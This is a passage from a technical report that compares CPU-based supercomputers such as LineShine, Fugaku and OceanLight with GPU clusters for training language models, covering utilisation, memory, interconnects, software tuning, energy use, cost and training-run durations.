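Slow code can make scaling look better. After tuning, a D2AR training step took 4.98 seconds on one node and about 6.5 seconds on 20,480 nodes, an increase of about 1.6 seconds. With the untuned software, a step took 51.31 seconds on one node. If the full machine had added the same 1.6 seconds, the scaling efficiency would have been 97 percent instead of 76 percent, but utilisation would have been about 2 percent instead of 15.7 percent.

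Training on GPUs can also scale well while running far below peak speed. Dash and colleagues measured a weak-scaling efficiency of 100 percent for models with 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters, but the GPUs ran at only 36 and 32 percent of their peak, respectively.

### Memory bandwidth

A processor cannot use its arithmetic units while it waits for data, so slow memory is an obvious possible cause of low utilization. The table extends the earlier comparison of 16-bit peak and memory bandwidth to more GPUs. A chip with more FLOP per byte depends more on reusing data.

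| Processor | 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte | Best share of 16-bit peak above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX | 12.3 | 1.0 | 12 | 12.5% |
| LX2, from HBM | 240 | 4.0 | 60 | 15.7% |
| MI250X die | 191.5 | 1.6 | 120 | 33% |
| A100, 80 GB version | 312 | 2.0 | 153 | 55% |
| SW26010-Pro | 55.3 | 0.3 | 180 | 19% |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 23% |

Memory bandwidth does not appear to be the main cause of low utilisation. Relative to peak speed, the A64FX has the most bandwidth and the H100 the least, yet the A64FX has the lowest utilisation in the table. The A100 has less bandwidth relative to its peak than the LX2 but reaches more than three times the LX2's share of peak. Of the three CPUs, only the SW26010-Pro has a ratio of bandwidth to peak speed similar to a GPU's, and it had higher utilisation than the other two.

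The LX2's figure of 60 is too favourable, though, because most of a model's data has to stay in the slower DDR memory. At the bandwidths Zhang and colleagues measured, a cluster of cores needs about 67 operations per byte from its own HBM and 240 per byte from DDR, which is close to the H100's figure.

Large matrix multiplications exceed even that threshold. In D2AR, each cluster handled about 770 tokens, and multiplying their length-3,840 vectors by a weight matrix four times as wide takes about 620 operations per byte. Bandwidth matters more for attention and for small steps such as normalisation, and moving data into HBM nearly halved D2AR's step time at first. Even after all the tuning, including better use of HBM, one node reached only about 21 percent of its peak speed.

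### Caches and the shape of the matrices

A shortage of total cache does not explain the gap either. Cozma puts the LX2's second-level (L2) cache at 228 MB. The accelerators in CNIS have 8 MB of L2 cache each and reached a higher share of their peak on the same model. On the SW26010-Pro, BaGuaLu's matrix routine ran at 85.8 percent of peak with 256 KB of local memory per core.

The distance between the cached data and the matrix engines may matter more on the LX2. Each core can do about 512 16-bit operations per clock cycle. D2AR's matrix routine calculates blocks of 64 by 16 results. Each result is a sum, and to add one term to every sum in a block, a core needs 80 new inputs (160 bytes) and does 2,048 operations. At that rate the operations take about four cycles, so the core has to load about 40 bytes per cycle.

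Each core's own data cache holds only 32 KB, enough for a strip of inputs 64 numbers wide and 256 long. The sums in a large transformer have thousands of terms, so unless the program cuts them into short pieces, most inputs have to come from the L2 cache, which all 38 cores in a cluster share. Together, the cores would need about 1,500 bytes per cycle from it, which is a lot for one shared cache.

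Still, software can use most of the engines' peak speed when the matrices are huge. LineShine's score on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, equals about 73 percent of the full machine's 16-bit peak. The benchmark can be run with large, regular blocks, but in training, the model and the division of work determine the matrix shapes. A training program also has to run attention, normalisation and data conversions between the multiplications.

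### The same model on LineShine and on a GPU-type machine

*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* provides the best test of these explanations. Its team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tuned one program for both LineShine and CNIS (the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer). Each of the 5,632 CNIS nodes has two server CPUs and eight accelerators.

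An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The force on an atom depends on how quickly that energy changes as the atom moves, so the program has to differentiate the model once to get the forces and again to learn from errors in them. A training step therefore has four passes instead of the usual two. The team used FP32 because 16-bit arithmetic would be too inaccurate for the simulations that use the model.

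The table shows results for the largest model, a mixture of experts with 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.89 billion are active. The team used this model only to measure speed. They fully trained a smaller version with 1.09 billion parameters.

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 40,960 LX2 | 45,056 accelerators |
| FP32 peak per processor, teraFLOP/s | 120.6 | 65.5 |
| 16-bit peak per processor, teraFLOP/s | 240 | 470 |
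| Fast memory per processor | 32 GB at 4 TB/s | 64 GB at 1.8 TB/s |
| FP32 operations per byte needed | 30 | 36 |
| Training speed, petaFLOP/s | 1,200 | 1,048 |
| Share of FP32 peak | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| Weak-scaling efficiency, from an eighth of the machine | 90.3% | 93.8% |
| Strong-scaling efficiency, from an eighth of the machine | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Speed including start-up, petaFLOP/s | 1,033 | 762 |

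LineShine was about 14 percent faster than CNIS, although its theoretical FP32 speed is 67 percent higher. The choice of FP32 also favoured LineShine. Language models normally use 16-bit arithmetic, in which CNIS has a peak of 21 exaFLOP/s, compared with 9.8 for these LineShine nodes. The result is therefore not evidence that LineShine would train a language model faster.

Start-up took 24 minutes on LineShine and 18 minutes on CNIS. This lowered the overall speeds noticeably because the 1,000 training steps took only about two and a half hours on LineShine and 47 minutes on CNIS, but it would hardly matter in a run lasting weeks. D2AR's 1.54 exaFLOP/s should therefore be compared with the 1.20 exaFLOP/s reached during training, which the team calls its "peak" performance. D2AR's 16-bit format doubled the hardware's maximum speed, but D2AR trained only 29 percent faster. The two models are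 very different, but the comparison fits the view that the engines' raw speed was not the main limit.

The study also shows that utilisation depends on matrix size. A smaller model, with 2.47 billion parameters, reached 17.5 percent of peak on LineShine and 25.4 percent on CNIS, which is 72 percent of the larger model's utilisation on both machines. In the strong-scaling test, the team kept the total batch fixed while using eight times as many nodes, so each processor had less work. Both machines lost about half their efficiency, and the team attributes this to smaller matrix multiplications and more communication. Small matrices are a good explanation for low utilisation in general, but not for the gap between the CPU and the accelerator, because they reduce utilisation about equally on both.

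The memory balance doesn't explain the gap either, since the two processors need similar numbers of FP32 operations per byte. The size of the fast memory is a more likely cause. The LX2 has half as much as a CNIS accelerator, so it often has to copy a multiplication's inputs from DDR to HBM and then copy the result back. The team used a copying circuit on the chip for this, which moved large blocks up to 1.4 times as fast as the cores could. The circuit also loaded the next layer's data while the cores processed the current layer.

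### The cost of doing everything on one chip

The LX2 has no separate host, so scheduling and communication take up core time that could otherwise go to calculation. PyTorch's CPU version also lacks the asynchronous streams of its GPU version, which are queues of operations that proceed independently and let the chip calculate and exchange data at the same time.

As a substitute, the interatomic-potential team reserved five cores in each cluster of 38 LX2 cores for communication and one for the operating system, leaving 32 for calculation. If calculation speed depended only on the number of cores, reserving these six would take away 16 percent of the peak. Without that loss, LineShine's utilisation would have been about 29 percent, which would close about two-fifths of the gap to CNIS. This is an upper estimate, because the team found that 32 cores were enough to use all the memory bandwidth,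 so steps that wait for memory would not have run faster on more cores.

PyTorch's overhead took 24.2 percent of D2AR's training time, so removing all of it could make training at most 1.3 times as fast. The overhead was therefore not the main reason D2AR started at 2 percent of the peak. The new runtime removed nearly all of it, so little of the remaining gap can come from it.

### Links between processors

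GPU servers have fast links that let a few processors work almost like a single processor. NVIDIA's link gives each H100 about 450 GB/s in each direction to the other GPUs in its server, while a typical network connection gives it 50 GB/s to the rest of the cluster. These three CPU machines have no link like this joining many processors.

On LineShine, the ordinary network makes up for much of this. Each LX2 has about 100 GB/s of network bandwidth, or one byte for every 2,400 operations at its 16-bit peak. An H100 has one byte for every 2,200 operations for traffic within its server and one for every 20,000 for traffic leaving it. *CerebroSim* reports that LineShine's network adapters sit in the same package as the LX2 and can access both HBM and DDR directly, so messages need not pass through a separate host. Most of D2AR's losses occurred inside the node anyway.

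The missing link was a bigger problem on Fugaku because its A64FX processors are slow. An A100 is about 25 times as fast as an A64FX in 16-bit arithmetic and has more than twice the memory. Work that fits on a single A100 has to be spread over many Fugaku nodes, which then exchange results in every layer. These exchanges are necessary even if the network is fast relative to each chip. In the earlier 32-node Fugaku-LLM example, sending the data over one link took longer than the arithmetic.

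On OceanLight, the reduced bandwidth between groups of nodes is a plausible main cause. BaGuaLu's matrix routine was fast on one node, but in the full run most tokens had to cross the slow upper levels of the network to reach the experts and return. The team did not publish a breakdown separating this delay from slow operations within each node.

LineShine's network also narrows towards the top, but neither LineShine training run used it heavily. In the interatomic-potential study, the program divided the experts among groups of eight processes. One LX2 runs eight processes, so with the usual placement the all-to-all exchanges would stay inside a chip. Only the gradients had to cross the whole machine. The 90 percent weak-scaling efficiency therefore does not show that LineShine could efficiently train a mixture of experts as large as BaGuaLu's.

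Large batches also helped. The team used batches of about 15,000 atomic structures on LineShine and 4,000 on CNIS. In a small test, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the final energy error by less than 10 percent. The test did not cover batches of 15,000, so slower learning may offset some of LineShine's throughput.

### How much tuning achieved

The next table shows what programmers gained by tuning software for these machines. The figures for the interatomic potentials combine the reported speed-ups with the utilisation on an eighth of each machine.

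| Program | Before tuning | After tuning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM, May to September 2023 | 10% of FP32 peak | 25% | 2.5 |
| D2AR, one LineShine node | 2% of BF16 peak | 21% | 10.3 |
| Interatomic potentials, LineShine | 5% of FP32 peak | 27% | 5.0 |
| Interatomic potentials, CNIS | 13% of FP32 peak | 38% | 2.9 |

LineShine can run PyTorch, but the standard software used only 2 to 5 percent of the machine's peak speed. CNIS started at 13 percent. Its software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's platform for programming GPUs, so the team could use libraries already tuned for similar hardware. LineShine gained more from tuning because it started lower, but it still ended up using a smaller share of its peak than CNIS did.

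The work was well worth doing because making one LineShine node ten times faster helps training as much as adding nine more nodes. Any centre could pay a team of programmers more easily than it could buy nine more LineShines.

### What the tuning took

BaGuaLu reports the most concrete measure of effort, about 60,000 lines of code for a transformer's operations. One programmer finishing 50 lines per working day would need five to six years to write them. The count excludes the software for dividing the model, exchanging data and balancing the experts. Lines of code are a crude measure, though, since a short matrix routine can take months to tune.

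The number of people involved is another rough measure of the engineering effort. The D2AR paper has 17 authors and the interatomic-potential paper has 15, compared with eight for the Frontier study by Dash and colleagues and 12 for AxoNN. These lists include people who designed the models or prepared data, and they may leave out engineers at the supercomputing centres. Seven organisations worked on Fugaku-LLM for up to a year, although they also collected the data and trained a finished model.

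Neither LineShine paper reports how long its programming took, but the tuning could have taken many months. Programmers had access to the processor well before the machine's public unveiling. Guo and colleagues described tests on a 256-node pilot system with LX2 chips in August 2025. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* dates the unveiling to April 2026, the month of the first paper and a month before the second.

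Moving code between two kinds of GPU takes less rewriting than moving it from a GPU to a CPU. Dash and colleagues moved Megatron-DeepSpeed, the software that Fugaku-LLM also used, from NVIDIA's GPUs to AMD's. A tool called hipify translated code from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, into HIP, AMD's very similar one. The team still had to fix some parts by hand. For example, DeepSpeed normally compiles many of its operations when training starts, but this did not work on AMD's platform, so the team compiled them in advance. A direct translation would be much less useful on a CPU, because routines written for thousands of GPU threads do not suit a CPU's vector units and matrix engines.

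### How much of the work others can reuse

The parts of a training program that divide the model are the easiest to reuse. The interatomic-potential team ran the same framework, Janus, on both of its machines and kept most of the model's code independent of the hardware. For LineShine, the team mainly had to add the substitute for asynchronous streams and the copying between DDR and HBM.

LineShine's users also start with more standard software than BaGuaLu's programmers had. The interatomic-potential team used PyTorch 2.10, a newer version than it had on CNIS. It also used OpenMPI, a common communication library, and KML, Huawei's mathematics library for its Arm server processors. A scientist can therefore get a model running without first writing a matrix routine, but making it run fast still takes specialists, as the low starting points in the table show.

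The two LineShine teams show little sign so far of sharing their improvements. Within about a month of each other, each presented its own ways to overlap communication with calculation, manage HBM and speed up matrix multiplication. Yutong Lu, of Sun Yat-Sen University and the Shenzhen supercomputing centre, is an author of both papers, so the centre may be able to turn such work into common libraries. The newer matrix and attention routines for the LX2 would be a good basis for those libraries.

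D2AR's matrix routine and OceanLight's SwFormer choose their block shapes automatically, which saves programmers much trial and error. Such automatic tuning works well for choosing among existing routines, but programmers first have to write fast routines for the chip.

Older work on the other two machines has had limited further use, since some of the developers on both moved to GPUs for their next language models. The routines would not carry over to LineShine anyway, because the A64FX has no matrix engines and the SW26010-Pro needs its own programming tools.

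### Low utilisation on new GPUs

The small gain in training speed that Domke and colleagues measured shows that low utilisation was also normal on GPUs when their matrix circuits were new. Even mature software can use a smaller share of peak speed on a newer chip. With AxoNN, Singh and colleagues reached 49 percent of peak on 4,096 A100s but 23 percent on 6,144 H100s, each with about three times the peak speed of an A100. The models and machines also differed, so the chip may not be the only cause. Still, D2AR's 15.7 percent looks much less like a failure of CPUs when compared with that 23 percent instead of MegaScale's 55 percent. D2AR also ran on a newly opened machine and used nearly seven times as many processors as AxoNN's H100 run.

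This makes 15.7 percent a poor estimate of what LineShine will achieve after a few years of work. But GPUs improved because NVIDIA and thousands of its customers kept tuning the same libraries, and each improvement reached everyone who used them. Fugaku and OceanLight never had a comparable community for language models. The LX2 has a better chance of getting one, because its matrix instructions follow an Arm standard and programmers can reuse some routines on other Arm chips. They would still have to adapt the memory management, since few of those chips have the LX2's combination of HBM, DDR and separate clusters.

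## How do these CPUs compare with GPUs in energy and cost, and are they catching up?

Training on LineShine takes about five times as much electricity per operation as the best run on Frontier, an American GPU supercomputer from 2022, and probably about 16 times as much as on a cluster of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs. CPU-based supercomputers have improved a great deal since Fugaku, but GPUs have improved about as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic that training mostly uses. In FP64, the format for scientific simulation, the LX2 has overtaken the newest GPUs, partly because GPU makers now devote less of the chip to FP64.

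### Speed per watt, chip by chip

The LX2 needs almost as much power as NVIDIA's H100 (690 W against 700 W) but has only a quarter of the H100's 16-bit speed. ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* traces the 690 W figure to a presentation at a supercomputing forum earlier this year. The table counts only the power of the chip, not the rest of the machine.

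| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s | FP64 peak, teraFLOP/s | Power, W | 16-bit gigaFLOP/s per watt | FP64 gigaFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 7.8 | 300 | 417 | 26 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 19.5 | 400 | 780 | 49 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 67 | 700 | 1,413 | 96 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 37 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 37 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 33 | 1,800 | 2,222 | 18 |
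| LX2 | 2026 | 241 | 60.3 | 690 | 349 | 87 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the LX2 performs fewer operations per watt than the V100, which NVIDIA introduced nine years earlier. In FP64, it comes close to the H100 and performs almost five times as many operations per watt as Rubin.

The LX2 is weak in 16-bit arithmetic partly because it is strong in FP64. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 and BF16 has 8, so an FP64 multiplier takes up about as much space as 40 BF16 multipliers. But the H100 is slightly faster than the LX2 in FP64 and four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic at about the same power, so there must be other causes.

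Manufacturing is probably one of them. TSMC made the A100 on a 7-nanometre process and the H100 on a newer one that uses less energy per operation. The LX2's process is not public, but if it is a 7-nanometre-class one, the A100 is the fairest comparison. Per watt, the A100 does 2.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the LX2, while the LX2 does 1.8 times as much 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic as the A100.

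Huawei's own AI accelerator gives a similar result. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C chips draws about 560 kW. The system has a 16-bit peak of about 300 petaFLOP/s, which makes 540 gigaFLOP/s per watt. The same calculation for the whole of LineShine gives 258. (Huawei has since announced the Ascend 950 series, whose main gains are in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.)

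Both comparisons suggest that using a general-purpose design like the LX2 roughly halves 16-bit efficiency. The rest of the LX2's gap to Rubin would then come from Rubin's newer manufacturing and six years of further GPU design.

### Energy per training run

Dividing D2AR's 1.54 exaFLOP/s by LineShine's 42.2 MW gives about 37 gigaFLOP/s per watt. TOP500 lists that power for the HPL benchmark, which ran on 22,680 nodes, while D2AR used 20,480. Scaling the power to D2AR's node count raises the efficiency to about 40. HPL also keeps the arithmetic units much busier than D2AR did, so the nodes may have drawn less power during training. If each processor drew 690 W and memory, network and power conversion drew nothing, the efficiency would be 55.

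The next table applies the same method to other runs. The last column shows the energy needed for 10^24 operations, about 34 times the training compute of Fugaku-LLM. The figures exclude cooling, except probably Rubin's.

| Run | Power | Training speed | GigaFLOP/s per watt | GWh per 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM (estimate) | 2.6 MW | 23 petaFLOP/s | 9 | 31 |
| D2AR on LineShine | 38 MW | 1,543 petaFLOP/s | 40 | 6.9 |
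| AxoNN on Frontier | 10.5 MW | 1,381 petaFLOP/s | 130 | 2.1 |
| ORBIT-2 on Frontier | 21 MW | 4,100 petaFLOP/s | 195 | 1.4 |
| H100 cluster at 40% utilisation | 1.4 kW per GPU | 396 teraFLOP/s per GPU | 283 | 1.0 |
| Rubin cluster at 40% utilisation | 2.5 kW per GPU | 1,600 teraFLOP/s per GPU | 640 | 0.4 |

The Frontier rows use the 24.6 MW that the machine drew during HPL, divided among its nodes. The last two rows are hypothetical clusters. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent utilisation when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s in 2024, so the assumed 40 percent is realistic for the H100. It may be optimistic for Rubin, since software for a new GPU is often immature. At the 23 percent that AxoNN reached on H100s, a Rubin cluster would deliver 368 gigaFLOP/s per watt, still nine times D2AR's figure.

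OceanLight is missing from the table because its operators have not published its power use. An unofficial figure from 2021 is about 35 MW. If that is right, BaGuaLu reached roughly 32 gigaFLOP/s per watt, not far below D2AR, although OceanLight is five years older.

Better software would improve LineShine's energy efficiency, but not enough to match the GPUs. If D2AR had reached 55 percent of peak, the best utilisation reported for a large A100 run, it would have trained at about 140 gigaFLOP/s per watt. ORBIT-2 exceeded that figure on four-year-old hardware running at 33 percent of peak.

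The two 13-billion-parameter Japanese models show the difference at a smaller scale. Training Fugaku-LLM used about 900 MWh if it took the estimated 15 days. Training LLM-jp-13B on 96 A100s probably used 30 to 70 MWh, assuming each GPU and its share of the server drew about 800 W. Fugaku used roughly 10 to 23 times as much energy per operation.

How LineShine compares with El Capitan, the GPU-based machine it displaced at the top of the TOP500, depends on the kind of work:

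| Benchmark | What limits it | LineShine, gigaFLOP/s per watt | El Capitan, gigaFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | FP64 arithmetic | 52 | 61 |
| HPL-MxP | lower-precision arithmetic | 188 | 563 |
| HPCG | memory | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The last two rows are approximate because they divide each score by the power measured during HPL. El Capitan is 17 percent more efficient in FP64 but three times as efficient in mixed precision, which is closer to what training needs. The two machines are nearly equal on HPCG. Fugaku falls between them at 0.54, based on the 29.9 MW it drew during HPL.

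### What the machines cost

Japan spent about 130 billion yen on Fugaku, or $1.2 billion at the time, including the development of the A64FX. Frontier cost about half as much two years later and has seven times Fugaku's peak 16-bit performance. Spread over six years of continuous use, Fugaku's price comes to about 14 cents per node-hour. At that rate, Fugaku-LLM's estimated 4.9 million node-hours would cost about $700,000, plus roughly $100,000 for electricity.

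Training LLM-jp-13B would have taken 37,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours, or $75,000 to $180,000 at $2 per hour, a typical price for renting an A100. Per operation, training on Fugaku cost around three to eight times as much. This comparison puts a price on Fugaku's time, although the government had already bought the machine.

Neither Chinese machine has a published price, though Morgan calls OceanLight expensive. China spent about 1.8 billion yuan, or $270 million, on OceanLight's predecessor, TaihuLight.

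We can still calculate how cheap LineShine would have to be to compete with GPUs for training. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes that a Rubin GPU bought in 2027 costs $72,000. It multiplies GPU prices by 1.5 to cover the rest of the computer, the network and the building, which brings the total to $108,000 per Rubin. At 40 percent utilisation, that is $67.50 per teraFLOP/s of training speed.

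An LX2 trained D2AR at 38 teraFLOP/s. To match Rubin's performance per dollar, each LX2 and its share of the rest of the machine would have to cost about $2,500, or about $115 million for all of LineShine. At $10 per gigabyte, the machine's 11.6 petabytes of DDR memory alone would cost about that much.

Electricity usually costs less than the hardware. With Matsuoka's assumptions of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 30 percent extra for cooling and other overheads, LineShine's power costs about $38 million a year at full load. A Rubin's electricity costs about 19 cents per hour, while its hardware costs $3.08 per hour when the price is spread over four years.

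But LineShine is so much less efficient that electricity becomes a significant cost. Running 10^24 operations on Rubin would cost about $610,000, counting hardware, power and Matsuoka's 25 cents per hour for staff and maintenance, while the electricity alone would cost about $710,000 on LineShine. A government that could buy Rubin GPUs at the assumed price would save little or nothing by training on an LX2 machine, even if it got the machine for free.

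### "Do We Still Need GPUs?"

In June 2026, the prominent supercomputing researchers Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka circulated a nine-page paper, *Do We Still Need GPUs? Rethinking AI and Scientific Computing on Future CPUs*. Dongarra created the Linpack benchmark used to rank the TOP500, Hoefler is a professor at ETH Zurich, and Matsuoka directs the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku. They submitted the paper to *Communications of the ACM*, a computer-science magazine, and followed it in July with a 24-page version that adds evidence from the A64FX and the LX2.

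They argue for general-purpose CPUs with matrix engines, HBM in the same package, and larger DDR memory outside it. Such a chip could do the work of both a CPU and a GPU, which might make separate accelerators unnecessary. Matsuoka calls LineShine the first machine of this kind to lead the TOP500 and sees the LX2 as a direct descendant of the A64FX. In his view, building these machines without GPUs is now a real option, just as a memory shortage is making GPUs more expensive.

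The A64FX is good evidence that a CPU can use HBM well. Fugaku, which uses the A64FX, is still third on HPCG, ahead of Frontier, although Frontier is two years newer and has about three times the HPL score. But the A64FX has no matrix engines, so it can't show whether a CPU can replace a GPU for AI.

The LX2 adds that missing part. LineShine reached 80 percent of its peak on HPL, while ServeTheHome puts the three American exascale machines at 50 to 65 percent. D2AR showed that the chip can also train a transformer with billions of parameters. Another advantage, according to TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops*, is that programs don't have to copy data between a CPU and an accelerator. Some GPU makers have removed that step too. El Capitan's processors, for example, combine CPU cores and a GPU in one package with shared memory.

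Matrix engines succeeded on LineShine, but Domke and colleagues had seen little reason for supercomputing centres to seek more of them, because few scientific programs spend much time on matrix multiplication. They estimated that the engines would increase the total scientific work of existing machines by only about 10%. That may still be right for science, but a centre that also wants to train neural networks has a much stronger reason to buy matrix engines.

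Matsuoka considers LineShine "a few years behind" on the measures that matter for AI, citing its small gain from mixed precision, its energy efficiency and its old type of HBM. He also writes that it is "not yet evidence of superior AI-inference economics". Inference means using a finished model. When the model generates text, its speed usually depends on memory bandwidth. The LX2 has 5.8 GB/s of HBM bandwidth per watt, more than the H100's 4.8 and about half of Rubin's, which is 10.7 or 12.2 depending on which of NVIDIA's two bandwidth figures applies. CPUs of this kind are therefore much closer to GPUs when generating text than when training, as long as the model fits in HBM.

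For the same training speed, LineShine needs more HBM than a Rubin system, as well as a great deal of DDR, which weakens the memory shortage as an argument for training on LX2 chips. The LX2 has 0.13 GB of HBM per 16-bit teraFLOP/s, compared with 0.07 GB for Rubin. Matsuoka estimates that memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an accelerator's parts, so a design that needed less of it could save a lot. LineShine's advantage is that its HBM, according to Matsuoka, is made in China and so is priced outside the world market.

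### GPUs and scientific computing

A second argument for CPUs has little to do with training. Many scientists need FP64, and GPU makers are cutting it back. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) gives AMD's MI455X, a new AI accelerator, an FP64 peak of only 5 teraFLOP/s, which is less than a tenth of the LX2's.

The same paper examines 131 routines from scientific programs. Memory bandwidth limits most of them on current machines, but a large enough cut in FP64 speed would make arithmetic the limit instead. This happens when a routine does more operations per byte than the chip's ratio of FP64 speed to memory bandwidth. The paper puts this ratio at about 1.5 on Rubin, assuming a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, and at 0.21 on the MI455X. About 50 of the routines would exceed it on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. On the LX2 the ratio is 15 for data in HBM, so FP64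 speed would rarely be the limit.

*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues the opposite. Software can break each FP64 number into several small ones, multiply those on a GPU's 8-bit circuits, and combine the results. These circuits are so fast that the extra multiplications would add almost no time when memory is the bottleneck. The overhead of breaking up the numbers is still uncertain, and the paper calls it the "pivotal open constant". The method mainly helps with matrix multiplication, which many scientific programs use little.

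If emulation works well, the LX2 will lose its clearest advantage. If it doesn't, a national centre that serves both scientists and AI developers could reasonably choose a CPU-based machine and accept slower training, though that reasoning doesn't apply to a company that only trains language models.

### The case for keeping GPUs

Each of the LX2's 304 general-purpose cores needs its own circuits to fetch and decode instructions, predict which way a program will branch, and run an operating system. A GPU's arithmetic units share more of this control circuitry, which leaves more area and power for calculation. Matrix engines reduce the CPU's disadvantage. The comparisons with the A100 and the Ascend 910C suggest that the remaining disadvantage and the LX2's other design choices together account for around a factor of two.

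Low-precision formats are a growing problem for CPUs. Lockwood lists the LX2's 8-bit peak as 960 trillion operations per second, but these are integer operations. 8-bit integers cover a narrow range, so they suit inference better than training. Recent NVIDIA GPUs support 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit floating point for most of the matrix multiplication in training its V3 model in 2024. The 16-bit comparisons above therefore understate the GPU's advantage for developers who can train in these formats.

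GPUs also have a larger market and the better software that comes with it. *Ride the Wave*, a paper on the future of scientific computing, describes the field as a niche that depends on hardware and software made for much larger markets. The maker of a chip built for a few supercomputers has to recover its design costs from far fewer sales, unless a government covers them.

Intel has tried two designs of CPUs for this kind of work. Its Xeon Phi processors had dozens of cores with wide vector units, and from 2016 they could run without a host processor and had 16 GB of fast memory in the package. Intel discontinued them within a few years. In 2023 it released Xeon Max, which had matrix engines and 64 GB of HBM. At its base clock speed, the 56-core model has a 16-bit peak of about 109 teraFLOP/s and uses 350 W, or about 310 gigaFLOP/s per watt, close to the LX2's 349.

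Each node of Aurora, Intel's flagship supercomputer in the United States, has six Intel GPUs alongside its two Xeon Max chips. Intel's next generation of server processors kept the matrix engines but dropped the HBM. This is evidence against the idea that adding matrix engines and HBM to a CPU makes GPUs unnecessary, although Xeon Max was much slower than the LX2 at FP64 arithmetic, and nobody built a machine of LineShine's size from Xeon Max alone.

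Matrix engines are nevertheless spreading through the CPU market. Arm's SME is a common standard, and in 2026 an industry group for x86, the instruction set Intel and AMD use, published a specification called ACE. Lam and Nockert (2026) explain in *Is x86 ready to ACE it?* that ACE adds a second kind of matrix accelerator to the system Intel introduced with AMX. As of July, no available chip included ACE. If ordinary servers adopt such engines, programmers will have more reason to tune AI software for CPUs. That would reduce CPUs' software disadvantage, but GPUs would still have higher peak speeds.

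### Japan's choice for FugakuNEXT

RIKEN had more experience with large CPU-based machines than almost anyone when it planned Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, and it chose to add GPUs. In August 2025 it announced that NVIDIA would join Fujitsu in designing the machine. Fujitsu is developing an Arm CPU for it, MONAKA-X.

RIKEN's target is more than 600 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic within about 40 MW, slightly less power than LineShine uses. The 600 exaFLOP/s figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the peak would normally be half as high, about 300 exaFLOP/s. Using 16-bit arithmetic might halve it again to about 150 exaFLOP/s, which would be 14 times LineShine's 16-bit peak.

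The decision is strong evidence of what RIKEN expected to be practical by 2030, but weaker evidence against *Do We Still Need GPUs?*. This is because RIKEN made the decision ten months before LineShine entered the TOP500, and the paper is about what future CPUs could do. Matsuoka has a leading role in both the decision and the paper. A centre can believe that CPUs might eventually replace GPUs and still buy GPUs for a machine it needs running in four years.

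### Is the gap closing?

CPUs have become much faster. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that they rarely exceeded 1 teraFLOP/s at a time when an A100 GPU offered over 300 in 16-bit arithmetic. The A64FX was already an exception, and the LX2 has about 20 times its 16-bit speed. Rubin has 13 times that of the A100, so the GPU's lead per chip has fallen from about 25 times to 17.

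Most of that narrowing disappears after accounting for power, since an LX2 uses several times as much as an A64FX. For the whole machine, Fugaku has a 16-bit peak of about 65 gigaFLOP/s per watt, while an A100 server from the same year has about 380, or 5.8 times as much. LineShine has 258 and a Rubin site has about 1,600, or 6.2 times as much. The Rubin figure probably includes cooling, and the second ratio would be somewhat higher without it. By this measure, CPUs have improved about as fast as GPUs since 2020 but have not caught up.

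CPUs have compared better with GPUs in FP64. *Exascale's long shadow and the HPC being left behind* (Lockwood, 2020) describes how Fugaku and ARCHER2, a British machine, revived an old dispute over whether CPU-only supercomputers were too inefficient to count as leading systems. That criticism was already doubtful for FP64, because a prototype with A64FX chips had topped the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by HPL speed per watt, in November 2019. The current leader, a small French machine with NVIDIA chips from the H100's generation, reaches 73 gigaFLOP/s per watt, 41 percent more than LineShine. Machines built from newer AI chips may do worse on HPL, because those chips have less FP64 speed per watt.

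GPUs have also stopped improving in 16-bit arithmetic per watt, which matters for training. Rubin does about as much per watt as the B200, because NVIDIA put most of the new chip's gains into 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Better CPUs could therefore narrow the gap in 16-bit training over the next few years. Whether that would help depends on how many developers still train mainly in 16 bits by then.

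## How long would a frontier-scale training run take on these machines?

At the speed of the D2AR run, LineShine would take about 25 days to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model from December 2024. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would take LineShine about ten years.

### How large the largest runs are

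Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than any other known training run. It finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. Developers now rarely publish such figures, so outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 are rough, but some are a little over 10^27 operations.

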